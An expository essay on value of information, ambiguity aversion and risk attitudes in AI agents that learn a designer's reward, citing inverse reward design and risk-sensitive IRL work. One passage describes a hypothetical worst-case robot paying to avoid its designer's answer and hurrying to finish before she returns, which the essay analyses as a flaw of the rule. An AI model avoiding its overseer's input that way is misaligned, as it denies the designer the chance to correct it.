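The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers a Bayesian's expected utility. Let $P(k)$ be the probability that the designer gives answer $k$. Then

$$\sum_k P(k)\,\max_\pi\mathbb{E}[V_w(\pi)\mid k]\ \ge\ \max_\pi\sum_k P(k)\,\mathbb{E}[V_w(\pi)\mid k]$$

The left side is the value of hearing the answer and then choosing a policy, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The left side is at least as large because, after any answer, the robot can still choose the policy that looks best now. The answer has positive value if it might lead the robot to prefer a different policy.

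In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) explain that evidence is "free" if getting it changes neither the options nor the value of any outcome. The ending of a detective novel isn't free, because knowing it makes the book less enjoyable. A designer's answer isn't free either, because asking interrupts the designer, so a neutral robot asks only if the benefit of the answer outweighs the disruption.

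The theorem also covers agents with a curved $u$, but not every theory of risk aversion. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* gives a counterexample for Lara Buchak's theory, in which an agent starts from the worst result and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of its probability. In the example, that function is the square. Three states have probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. One lottery pays 2, 1 or 0 in these states, and another pays −1, 4 or 0. The agent values the first at 0.28 and the second at 0.14. If it learns that the third state is false, it values them at 1.11 and 1.22 and picks the second. If it learns that the third state is true, both pay 0. Finding out therefore gives the agent the same payoffs as the second lottery, which it currently values less than the first, so it would rather not know.

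### How caution changes the value of an answer

Suppose the robot can dust (worth 4), file by date or file by subject, and the designer will answer honestly and clearly. With the answer, the robot earns 10 under either hypothesis. Without it, a neutral robot expects 5 from filing and a worst-case robot settles for dusting. The answer is therefore worth 5 to the neutral robot and 6 to the worst-case robot. (If the worst-case robot could commit itself to a coin toss between the two filing orders, it would already have 5, and the answer would be worth 5 to it too.)

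Suppose the robot can't file by subject but has the scanner again, so its options are Steady, Coin and Bet on intent. If the designer wants date order, the answer raises the robot's return from 5 to 10. If the designer wants subject order, the robot uses the scanner and gets 5, as it would have without asking. The neutral robot values the answer at 2.5. The worst-case robot considers only the hypothesis under which the answer doesn't help, so it values the answer at 0 and won't ask if asking carries any penalty.

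| Robot | Value of the answer with Steady and both filing orders | Value of the answer with Steady, Coin and date order only |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5 | 2.5 |
| Multiplier, $\theta=5$ | 6 | 1.9 |
| Worst case | 6 | 0 |

The worst-case robot can also ask too much. If a robot can file either way and $p(w_1)=0.99$, the answer is worth 0.1 to a neutral robot and about 0.3 to the multiplier robot, but still 6 to the worst-case robot. The worst-case robot would give up most of the job's value to confirm something it already had good evidence for.

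### An answer that may be ironic

An answer can even have negative value. Suppose the robot can only dust or file by date, and long records show that exactly half of all designers want date order. A worst-case robot that trusts these records considers only distributions with $p(w_1)=1/2$, so it values filing by date at 5 and prefers it to dusting.

This designer, however, is sometimes ironic, and the robot has no idea how often. Let $r$ be the chance that an answer is literal, whichever order the designer wants. If the designer says "date order", Bayes' theorem gives

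$$p(w_1\mid\text{"date"})=\frac{\tfrac12 r}{\tfrac12 r+\tfrac12(1-r)}=r$$

If the designer answers "subject order", the probability of $w_1$ is $1-r$. Since $r$ could be anything from 0 to 1, so could the probability of $w_1$, whatever the designer says. This spreading of a precise probability into a range is called *dilation*. The worst-case value of filing by date falls from 5 to 0, so the robot dusts instead, which is worth 4. If it foresees this, it will give up as much as 1 point to avoid hearing the answer, and it might hurry to finish before its designer comes back.

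The plant on the desk caused the same problem. The plan with the best worst case is again to ignore the observation and file by date, which has an expected return of 5 for every $r$. Grünwald and Halpern note in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that many doctors do much the same when they ignore a patient's address, which may be related to the disease in some unknown way.

The robot can solve this problem if it knows something about the designer's habits. If it knows that $r$ is at least $r_0$, it can file if the answer is "date" and dust if it is "subject". Its worst-case average is then $5r_0+2$, which is more than the 5 it gets without the answer when $r_0$ is above 0.6. At $r_0=0.9$, the answer raises the worst-case average by 1.5.

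A neutral robot avoids dilation by using a single estimate of $r$, but that estimate can be wrong. If it believes that $r$ is 0.9, it also files after "date" and dusts after "subject", and expects 6.5. If $r$ is really 0.3, it gets 3.5 on average, which is 1.5 less than if it had never listened. Good's theorem guarantees an improvement only according to the agent's own probabilities. Grünwald and Halpern likewise show that a Bayesian who starts from a standard uninformative prior and has little data can do worse than someone who ignores the information. With more data, the Bayesian does almost as well as that person in the worst case and much better in most other cases.

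### Two replies

Bradley and Steele think that paying to avoid free evidence seems irrational, but they also want to let people hold sets of probabilities. They propose a more permissive rule than the worst-case rule, which excludes an option only if another option is better according to every distribution in the set. When an agent doesn't know what it will choose later, each distribution gives a range of values for listening, and one option beats another only if its whole range is higher than the other's.

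Suppose the robot can give up half a point to avoid hearing its ironic designer's answer, which would make filing by date worth 4.5. If it listens, the permissive rule would allow both filing and dusting after either answer. Under the distribution with $r=1$, listening could therefore be worth anything from 2, if the robot always makes the wrong choice, to 7, if it always makes the right one. Neither listening nor avoiding the answer is better in every case, so the robot may do either.

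Bradley and Steele prove that, under this rule, an agent is always allowed to take free evidence. By Good's theorem, a Bayesian with any one of the distributions in the set would do at least as well by listening and then choosing well as by not listening. The permissive rule never excludes the choices that this Bayesian would make, so the top of the range for listening is always at least the value of not listening. They also argue that no plausible rule for sets of probabilities improves on this by always forbidding an agent to pay to avoid free evidence.

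If a builder told the robot to listen whenever the rule allows it, the robot would always listen to free answers. But the rule also allows the robot to dust after either answer, for a return of 4, so it might listen and still do worse than if it had filed straight away.

Ye replies that evidence is always worth having for a *resolute* agent, one that is certain to follow the plan that looked best in advance. Without an answer, the robot has two plans, to file or to dust. Getting an answer adds two more, to file only if the answer is "date" or only if it is "subject". The original two are still available, so the best of the four can't be worse than the best of the original two, however the robot ranks them.

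This is the better reply for a robot, since its builder can commit it to a plan. The robot will then listen to its ironic designer if listening doesn't reduce its reward, and file by date anyway. But being resolute only prevents the robot from assigning an answer a negative value. When the scanner is available and filing by subject isn't, a resolute worst-case robot still values an honest answer at 0, so it won't give up any reward to ask.

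### Do people pay not to know?

Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020), in *A Test of Information Aversion*, tested whether people would give up money to avoid information that creates ambiguity. They used two urns, each with 21 balls:

- 5 green balls marked 1
- 5 blue balls marked 2
- 11 balls that were either green and marked 3 or blue and marked 4, in an unknown proportion

Participants chose between two bets. The first paid €10 on a 1 or 2, the second paid €10 on a 3 or 4, and both paid €4 otherwise. The chances of winning €10 were known: 10/21 for the first bet and 11/21 for the second.

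For the second urn, the experimenters drew a ball and announced its colour before participants chose a bet. If the ball was green, the first bet's chance of winning could be anything from 5/16 to 1, and the second's anything from 0 to 11/16. To make up for this, both bets on the second urn paid 50 cents more, win or lose. Participants then chose between their bet on the first urn and their bet on the second.

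Of 115 participants, 61.7% gave up the 50 cents and kept the bet on the urn with the hidden colour. Of the 39 whom a separate test classed as ambiguity averse, 76.9% did. Maxmin expected utility predicts this choice for people who are unsure enough about the urn. Someone whose utility is linear in money and who thinks that between four and seven balls are marked 3 would want at least 48 cents to accept the bet with the known colour.

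These results support the link with ambiguity aversion, but they also suggest another cause. About 54% of the other participants gave up the money too, although most of them were neutral about ambiguity and had no reason to. Everyone also already knew the colour of the second ball, so the experiment measured how much people disliked a bet with partial information, which isn't quite the same as refusing to hear something. The published version, Pasichnichenko and Kops's *Testing Negative Value of Information and Ambiguity Aversion*, reports that information can have a negative value when it makes hedging impossible, and that neither a dislike of complexity nor messages of doubtful reliability reproduce the result.

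The point about doubtful messages matters here because the ironic designer sends them. Shishkin and Ortoleva tested such messages in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation* (2019). Participants bet on the colour of a ball from an urn with 50 balls of each colour, and a computer then reported the ball's colour. A chip drawn from a bag with an unknown mixture of two colours determined whether the report was true or reversed. If people updated each distribution separately, those who were ambiguity averse would value their bets less after any message and would pay to avoid it. But the ambiguity-averse participants typically didn't change their valuations and valued the message at zero.

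People seem to treat such a message the way the doctor treats the address. Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest that people may be following a plan they made in advance or choosing not to process the message. A robot will give up reward to avoid its designer's answer only if its builder gives it an updating rule that most people don't appear to use in this situation.

### Systems that choose their own questions

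Researchers have built systems that pick questions for a designer, and these systems often use one rule for asking and another for acting. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) extends inverse reward design by asking the designer to choose between several proxy reward functions. In its example, Alice wants a program to book cheap flights, but would pay \$5 extra to avoid a layover and \$3 extra to avoid flying overnight. She forgets to mention overnight flights because the best flight in the training set is in the daytime. The program offers her two reward functions, one that would make it book a \$6 overnight flight and another that would make it book an \$8 daytime flight, and she chooses the second. Neither flight is the best available, but the program can learn from her choice that she prefers to avoid flying overnight, which it could not learn from her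 favourite flight.

The system asks the question with the highest expected *information gain*:

$$H(\text{answer})-\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer}\mid w)\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the answer is. The second term subtracts the unpredictability that would remain if the system knew the true reward, which keeps the system from asking questions that Alice would answer more or less at random.

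Mindermann and colleagues tested their system by having it ask a simulated designer 20 questions, usually with a million possible reward functions. After about five answers, even small questions chosen at random led to better behaviour in new environments than the original method, and choosing the questions actively helped substantially more. However, no question could reveal how the designer felt about something absent from the training environment, such as lava. The system plans its actions with the posterior mean reward, so it is neutral towards ambiguity about the true reward.

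In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019), the robot chooses its questions by how badly it might be doing. It finds the most probable reward function and the best policy for it. It then samples reward functions from the posterior and calculates, for each state, how much return this policy would lose under each one compared with the best policy for that reward function. The robot asks for help in the state where the 95th percentile of these losses, known as the *value at risk*, is highest. It stops asking when the highest value at risk falls below a chosen limit, such as 5% of the best possible return.

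On small grid maps, this reduced losses faster than asking where the robot was least sure which action to take. In one example, the older method asked about a type of cell that the robot couldn't avoid, so the answer wouldn't have helped. When the designer instead marked the good and bad parts of the robot's own routes, a method based on information gain learned more from each question. But it took 866 seconds to choose a question, compared with 0.01 seconds for the method of Brown and colleagues.

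This robot is cautious when asking questions, but it then acts on the most probable reward alone. That is reasonable if its questions have already reduced the possible losses and the 95th percentile captures the losses that matter.

### One rule for asking, another for acting

The office robot example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose the robot can ask one of two questions. The first is whether the designer prefers blue or black folders. The two are equally likely, and the right colour is worth 1 point and the wrong one 0. The second is whether the oldest papers include a contract. As before, there is a 1% chance that they do, and shredding them is worth −2,000 points if they do and 10 if they don't. Leaving them alone is worth 0.

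| What the robot uses to compare questions | Folder question | Contract question |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | 1 | 0.08 |
| Gain in average reward | 0.5 | 9.9 |
| Gain in worst-case reward | 1 | 0 |
| 95th-percentile loss of the most probable plan | 1 | 0 |
| 99.5th-percentile loss of the most probable plan | 1 | 2,000 |
| Reduction in worst-case regret | 1 | 10 |

The question about the folders' colour has the higher information gain because the colour is harder to predict. Information gain doesn't measure how much is at stake. The worst-case robot would gain nothing by asking about the contract, since it wouldn't shred the papers without asking and still wouldn't if it learned that there was a contract.

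The value-at-risk rule does worst here. Shredding is the most probable plan, and a 95th-percentile cutoff leaves out a 1% chance of disaster. Once the robot knows the folder colour, its highest value at risk is 0, so it stops asking and shreds the papers. A percentile of 99.5 would prevent this, but the builder would have to know in advance how rare the important hypotheses might be.

Using the same rule for asking and acting works well for a neutral robot, which asks about the contract and leaves the papers alone if it gets no answer. But a worst-case robot's caution can remove its reason to ask, so a builder who wants worst-case planning should give the robot a separate reason. One way is to combine the information-gain questions of Mindermann and colleagues with the worst-case planner from the original inverse reward design paper. The robot would still ask about the folders first, but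 it would keep learning about the reward and stay careful in the meantime, much as the agent of Kazemipour and colleagues does with rewards it hasn't observed.

Average reward or worst-case regret would be a better basis for choosing questions. Regret counts the 10 points that the robot misses by leaving harmless papers alone, so learning that they are harmless has some value. A robot can use either measure to choose its questions and still plan cautiously, as long as its builder has committed it not to abandon a good plan in response to an unclear answer.

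### Wording the question

The wording of a question can change its value as much as the robot's attitude does. A question is good for a cautious robot when every likely answer lets it do better than its current plan. If the robot asks "May I shred these papers?", the answer is worth nothing to a worst-case robot, because a "no" leaves it no better off than before. It could instead say "Please take out anything you need, and I'll shred the rest." If removing a contract leaves almost all of the benefit, the robot gets about 10 under both hypotheses, so the reply is worth about 10 even in the worst case. Similarly, for the worst-case robot with a scanner, asking about filing order becomes worth 5 if the robot can also file by subject.

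The answer should also be hard to misread. The robot could sort a few papers each way and ask the designer to point to the better pile, which leaves less room for irony than an open question. It could also check the designer's earlier answers against what the designer turned out to want. Under the plausibility rule of Löhr and colleagues with $\alpha=0.1$, five literal answers out of five would put $r$ at 0.63 or more, just above the 0.6 needed for the ironic designer's answer to be worth hearing.

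Partial answers are the most likely to do harm. In an example from *Value of Partial Information* (Eichberger and Pasichnichenko, 2025), an ambiguity-averse person has to guess which of two urns is in use, and can first see the colour of a ball drawn from it. When 4 of the 20 balls are of unknown colour, seeing the ball raises the value of the bet from 0.5 to about 0.6. With 10 more balls of unknown colour in unknown urns, seeing it can have a negative value.

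The robot should therefore try to learn at the same time whether the answer is literal. The ironic designer's answer alone is worth −1 to the worst-case robot. If the designer also makes clear whether the answer is literal, for example by saying "Date order, and I mean it", the robot learns which order they want. It then files by date half the time and dusts half the time, for an average of 7 instead of 5, so the answer and the clarification together are worth 2 points.

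## Counting the designer's caution twice

An agent may learn its reward from a designer who dislikes risk. If it learns from her choices between risky options, the reward already includes her risk aversion. An agent that then adds its own risk aversion will be more cautious than she wants.

Suppose a designer has square-root utility for money. A fair coin flip that pays \$100 or nothing gives her an average utility of $(10+0)/2=5$, the same as a sure \$25. An agent that has learned her utility exactly and maximises its average also values the flip at \$25. But if its builder makes it take the square root of her utility as well, the average becomes $(\sqrt{10}+0)/2\approx1.58$. That corresponds to a utility of 2.5, or \$6.25. The agent would take a sure \$10 instead of the flip, although she would reject that trade.

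Being cautious only across reward hypotheses doesn't cause this problem with the coin. The agent may be unsure how the designer wants her papers filed, but if every hypothesis gives her the same square-root utility for money, the coin has an average utility of 5 under all of them. The worst-case, CVaR and multiplier agents therefore all value it at \$25.

The problem returns when the agent has to act on a guess about what she wants. Suppose a filing job is worth \$100 to her if she wants date order and nothing if she doesn't, and the two cases are equally likely. Applying a square-root $\varphi$ to her utility lowers the job's value from \$25 to \$6.25.

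### What the reward measures

Whether a learned reward includes the designer's caution depends on the data it was learned from. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma notes that utility can mean either how good a result is or whatever set of numbers represents a person's choices. Numbers fitted to choices between gambles include any dislike of risk, while numbers based on ratings of guaranteed results include only diminishing value, such as the second \$50 mattering less than the first.

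A person might value every pound equally and still prefer a sure £100 to a 50% chance of £300. Thoma calls this *pure* risk aversion, and points out that the usual way of building artificial agents excludes it. Engineers write an objective function that scores how good each result is, and make the agent maximise the average score. If the designer is more cautious than such an agent, adding some risk aversion to it may serve her better.

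*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, recommends keeping values and risk attitudes separate. In its example, Kate likes restaurant A more than twice as much as restaurant B, but she books B because A takes no reservations and she has only a 50% chance of getting in. Tate, who dislikes the food at A, also books B. An agent that gave each booking a single score could treat Kate and Tate alike, and would then choose the wrong restaurant for Kate if A started taking reservations.

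### When the agent is unsure how cautious she is

The agent may also be unsure about the designer's attitude to risk. Suppose it thinks she either is risk neutral and values the coin at \$50, or has square-root utility and values it at \$25. If it uses the lowest certainty equivalent, it values the coin at \$25, even when it is 99% sure that she is risk neutral. An agent that averages the two utility functions, each scaled from 0 at \$0 to 1 at \$100, values the coin at about \$38 when the hypotheses are equally likely and \$49.80 when it is 99% sure that she is risk neutral.

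Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, study the rule of taking the lowest certainty equivalent. For a set $W$ of utility functions, the value of a gamble $X$ is

$$V(X)=\inf_{v\in W}\ v^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}[v(X)]\big)$$

They present the rule as a counterpart of Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule, with a set of utility functions in place of a set of probability distributions. Because the rule compares amounts of money rather than utilities, the arbitrary zero point and unit of each utility function have no effect. But every function in $W$ must increase with money. The rule can therefore handle doubt about how much risk a designer will accept, but not about whether she wants date order or subject order.

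If every function in $W$ is a power of $x$ between 0 and 1, the lowest power always gives the lowest certainty equivalent. The most risk-averse hypothesis then makes every decision, and nobody could tell this agent from one that knows its designer to be that risk averse. With other sets, different functions can decide different choices. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give an example with $u_1(x)=-e^{-0.0002x}$ and $u_2(x)=x^{0.8}$, which produces these certainty equivalents:

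| Option | Under $u_1$ | Under $u_2$ | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: \$3,000 for certain | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| B: 80% chance of \$4,000 | 2,904 | 3,026 | 2,904 |
| C: 25% chance of \$3,000 | 598 | 530 | 530 |
| D: 20% chance of \$4,000 | 583 | 535 | 535 |

A designer with $u_1$ would choose A over B and C over D. A designer with $u_2$ would choose B and D. The cautious agent chooses A and D, which neither designer would do.

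The model was meant to explain why people themselves often choose A and D, as more than half of the 95 people did in an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In the model, a person is unsure how to value a gamble and cautiously uses the lowest plausible figure. For an even chance of \$10,000 or nothing, she might think anything from \$3,500 to \$4,500 is reasonable and say she would pay at most \$3,500.

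This creates another way to count caution twice. If an agent treats her \$3,500 as a noisy estimate, accurate to within \$500, and takes the low end, it values the gamble at \$3,000, even though she had already taken the low end of her own range. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2022), in *Caution and Reference Effects*, show that this kind of caution can also produce loss aversion. So when an agent sees a designer work hard to avoid a loss, she may be acting on doubts about her own values rather than on how bad the loss would be for her.

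### What a sum of rewards can express

Most agents maximise the expected sum of the rewards from each step. As with the 100 desks, applying a curve to each step's reward separately does not make the agent cautious about the total.

Suppose the office robot has two jobs, each with an even chance of earning \$50 or nothing. One coin flip could make both jobs succeed or both fail, each job could have its own flip, or one flip could decide which one succeeds.

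| How the coins work | Average total | Sum of square roots for each job | Certainty equivalent with square-root utility for the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both jobs succeed or fail together | \$50 | 7.07 | \$25 |
| Separate coins | \$50 | 7.07 | \$36.40 |
| Exactly one job succeeds | \$50 | 7.07 | \$50 |

Each job has the same chance of success in all three cases, so a reward that scores each job separately and adds the scores has the same expected total in all three. But a designer with square-root utility for the total cares a great deal about which case she faces. If her reward function gives one point per dollar, it leaves out her risk aversion, and a builder who applies a square root to the total corrects that omission.

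She can also put her attitude into the reward herself, by having the robot store its running total and rewarding each change in the total's square root. Going from \$0 to \$50 then earns 7.07, and going from \$50 to \$100 earns another 2.93. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the square root of the final total. If the builder then applies another square root to the sum, the value of the first case falls from \$25 to \$6.25.

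Some attitudes to risk can't be expressed by a reward function, even one that depends on everything that has happened. An expected sum of rewards is still an average over possible histories, so it obeys the independence axiom. If the reward for receiving nothing is 0, choosing A over B requires $u(3000)>0.8\,u(4000)$. Choosing D over C requires $0.2\,u(4000)>0.25\,u(3000)$, and multiplying both sides by 4 gives $0.8\,u(4000)>u(3000)$, which contradicts the first condition. So no reward function fits a designer who really prefers A to B and D to C. An agent that values each option at the lower of its certainty equivalents under $u_1$ and $u_2$ does fit her. The two functions then describe her caution, not the agent's doubts about her, so an agent that uses both is counting her caution only once.

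### Inferring a person's attitude to risk

Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator maximises expected reward. If she is risk averse, it may infer the wrong reward function to explain her caution. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017) assumes instead that she uses some *coherent risk measure*, a family that includes CVaR. Using such a measure is equivalent to planning for the worst expected outcome across a set of probability distributions, so the task is to infer that set from her behaviour.

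Ten people played a driving game in which they followed an erratic car as closely as they could without passing it. Every two seconds the leading car made one of five movements, and it braked sharply 2.5% of the time. The algorithm started with all possible probabilities for the five movements and used each stretch of driving to rule some out. For example, if a driver stayed close just before the leading car's next move, the algorithm could rule out high probabilities of sharp braking.

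The method predicted following distance better than a risk-neutral model for eight of the ten drivers, by about 30% at best. For one of the other two, its error was about twice the risk-neutral model's, because a minute of driving had ruled out almost none of the possibilities.

In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) repeated the test in a realistic simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They also inferred how each driver weighed goals such as staying close and driving smoothly. One very cautious driver kept about six car lengths back, and the risk-sensitive model predicted that distance about 22% better than the risk-neutral model did. The inferred probability that the leader would brake ranged from about 0.5 to 0.85, although the true probability was 0.3.

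This range suggests that the driver wasn't only risk averse. A driver who knew the odds and disliked risk would plan for a set of probabilities that included 0.3. This driver probably overestimated how often the leader braked, unless the model's estimate was wrong. Singh and colleagues hadn't told the drivers the odds, and they describe the inferred set as a mixture of overweighting and ambiguity. They also suspect the model overfitted slightly.

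An agent that copies this driver's caution could make a serious mistake. If it has good data showing that the leader brakes 30% of the time, it should combine that figure with her attitude to crashes. Planning for 85% would copy her lack of information as well as her values. If the agent then adds a margin for its own uncertainty about the odds, it allows for both her ignorance and its own.

Other methods use different evidence. *Gradient-based inverse risk-sensitive reinforcement learning* (2017) uses models from behavioural psychology and economics and tests them on a gridworld and on a model of ride-sharing passengers built from a company's prices and travel times. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) has the agent ask questions. Questions that state the odds could separate attitudes to risk from beliefs about how likely each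 outcome is, which demonstrations on the road can't do.

People's answers aren't always stable, though. Clatterbuck and colleagues review evidence that hypothetical choices between lotteries depend heavily on the stakes, the context and the wording. In one well-known experiment, 72% of people preferred a sure option when the choice was described as saving lives, but 78% preferred the gamble when the same choice was described as deaths. Asking people how willing they are to take risks gave more reliable results, including in a survey of 22,000 Germans. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest sorting users into broad classes of risk attitude instead of fitting a precise curve to each one. That seems sensible for a builder too, since a precise curve fitted to unstable answers would give her false confidence that the agent had counted her caution exactly once.

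### Whose attitude should govern?

An agent may be wrong to adopt a person's attitude to risk even if it knows that attitude exactly. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models. A *proxy agent* represents its user and should take the risks the user would take. An *off-the-shelf tool* exists to get good results, so its developers set its attitude to risk or offer a few versions with different attitudes, much as pension providers offer conservative and aggressive funds.

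The choice depends partly on why people dislike risk. Some avoid it only as a way to get what they want, and they may welcome a better way. In a hypothetical comparison that the report cites, \$10,000 invested in 1970 grew to about \$390,000 by 2014 in a conservative portfolio and \$892,000 in an aggressive one, but the aggressive portfolio's largest loss was 44%, compared with 14% for the conservative one. Other people mind the risk itself, and would feel wronged by an adviser who gambled with their savings, even if the gamble made them money.

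Under Lara Buchak's Risk Principle, an agent that doesn't know the user's attitude to risk should assume the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. For the coin, this gives the same answer as using the lowest certainty equivalent. Buchak's example is a carpool driver who finds that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive without the belts, but not to fix them and arrive late.

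Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this principle counts the harm of exposing people to losses but overlooks the harm of depriving them of gains. The coin example supports their objection. An agent that wrongly assumes square-root utility would take a sure \$26 over a coin worth \$50 to a risk-neutral designer, which loses her \$24. An agent that wrongly assumes neutrality would turn down a sure \$49 for a coin worth \$25 to a risk-averse designer, which also loses her \$24. When the losses are equal, as here, the agent should go by which attitude is more likely. The principle is more convincing when one of the errors could cause serious harm, as with the seatbelts.

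Thoma asks whether the agent acts for an individual user or for someone who controls many agents, such as a developer or regulator, and calls this related question the *moral proxy problem*. In one example, a rescue centre can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would save the one, and Thoma considers that reasonable. But if a developer's systems face this choice 100 times, always taking the safe option saves 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma concludes that agents acting for individuals should sometimes be risk averse, while agents acting for developers should be risk neutral in each such choice.

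Both answers have problems. Risk-averse agents would almost certainly save fewer people overall. Risk-neutral agents would make choices their users wouldn't endorse, and it seems unfair to hold a user responsible for a choice that makes sense only as part of a large total.

Thoma's argument for neutrality assumes that the gambles are independent, as rescues in different places usually are. Errors in a reward model that thousands of agents share are not independent, so a developer can be neutral about ordinary bad luck and still have good reason to be cautious about those errors. The office robot with 100 desks to tidy for one designer is a similar case.

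### Would she want caution about her own intent?

Clatterbuck and colleagues mention ambiguity aversion but concentrate on people's desire to avoid bad outcomes. A designer's attitude to gambles doesn't settle how an agent should handle doubt about her wishes, because she usually knows them herself. If she wants her files in date order, she wants the robot to file by date, and its caution doesn't help her. But she has to judge the robot's rule in advance, without knowing when it will misread her.

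The designer's dislike of a ruined desk belongs in the reward, whether a scanner or a misunderstanding ruins it. She should therefore want ambiguity aversion only if she distrusts the robot's probabilities, and in that case she probably should.

She can't easily express this in the reward function, which usually scores results and not how sure the robot was of her wishes. The instruction "be careful" is also unclear. The robot can't tell whether she wants it to be careful with the scanner or careful about guessing what she wants, or whether she is asking for more caution than it has already learned from her choices.

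Dusting is worth 4, while scanning and filing by date are each worth either 10 or 0. The robot could ask two clearer questions: how likely the scanner must be to work before she would prefer scanning to dusting, and how sure the robot must be that she wants date order before it files that way.

| Scanner must work with probability | Robot must be this sure of date order | What her answers suggest |
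|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | The reward already includes her caution, so add none |
| 63% | 63% | The reward leaves out her risk aversion, so apply a square root to outcomes |
| 40% | 60% | She wants caution only about her intent |

The answers in the last row would fit CVaR with $q=2/3$, or the multiplier rule with $\theta\approx6$. The robot should also ask her how sure it must be before filing by subject. If she says 60% again, she distrusts its probabilities in both directions. If she says 20%, she may just think it overestimates how often people want date order, and correcting that estimate would be better than adding caution.

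People answer hypothetical questions unreliably, so the robot should treat these figures as rough and check them against her reactions to real jobs. The builder also needs to know whether her answers already allow for the robot's mistakes. If she asks for 60% because the robot has misread her before, and the builder also lowers $q$ because of the same mistakes, the robot will again be more cautious than she wants. The builder should either set $q$ from the robot's record and ask her to assume its probabilities are accurate, or use her answers and add no further margin.
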